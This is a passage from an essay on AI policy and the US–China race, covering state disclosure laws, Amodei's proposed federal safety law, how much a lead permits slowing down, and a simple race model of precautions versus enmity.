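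These laws are still much weaker than the fine in the example. They require companies to disclose and report but do not limit speed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports a maximum fine of 1 million dollars for a first violation. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, so that fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The Illinois audits also begin after the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared a catastrophic swarm.

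Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the most advanced models. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says the law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Currently, no American law obliges one company to slow down when another does.

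### How much can American companies slow down?

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and this affects what American companies say they can do. In his September essay, Amodei argues that developers in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) examines that rule and accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

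If American companies are nine months ahead and then work at half speed while Chinese companies keep their pace, they will lose their whole lead after eighteen months. The slowdown will have gained nine months for safety research, the most the rule allows. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two", which under this rule would require a longer American lead or slower Chinese progress. This estimate is too pessimistic if Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, since slowing the leaders would then slow the followers too.

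Amodei therefore wants the United States to keep its controls on exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs three bills for this purpose and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains what a lead would consist of. A country may have the best model but fewer factories, less energy or a weaker robotics industry. Bauschard also cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics warning that if China thought American companies were close to AI that matches people, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. The same lead that gives American companies time to be careful therefore gives China a reason to fear them. This is a security dilemma in the full sense, and it includes American companies even though they do not face one among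 themselves.

The two governments have taken small steps. In September President Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) describes plans for the two leaders to discuss AI policy with the heads of the largest AI companies. After the visit, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

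The race model helps in choosing between lengthening the lead and calming the rival. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take precautions of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the follower's enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can take precautions of 0.8. If export controls lengthened the lead to 0.6 but raised China's enmity to 1, the leader could take precautions of only 0.6.
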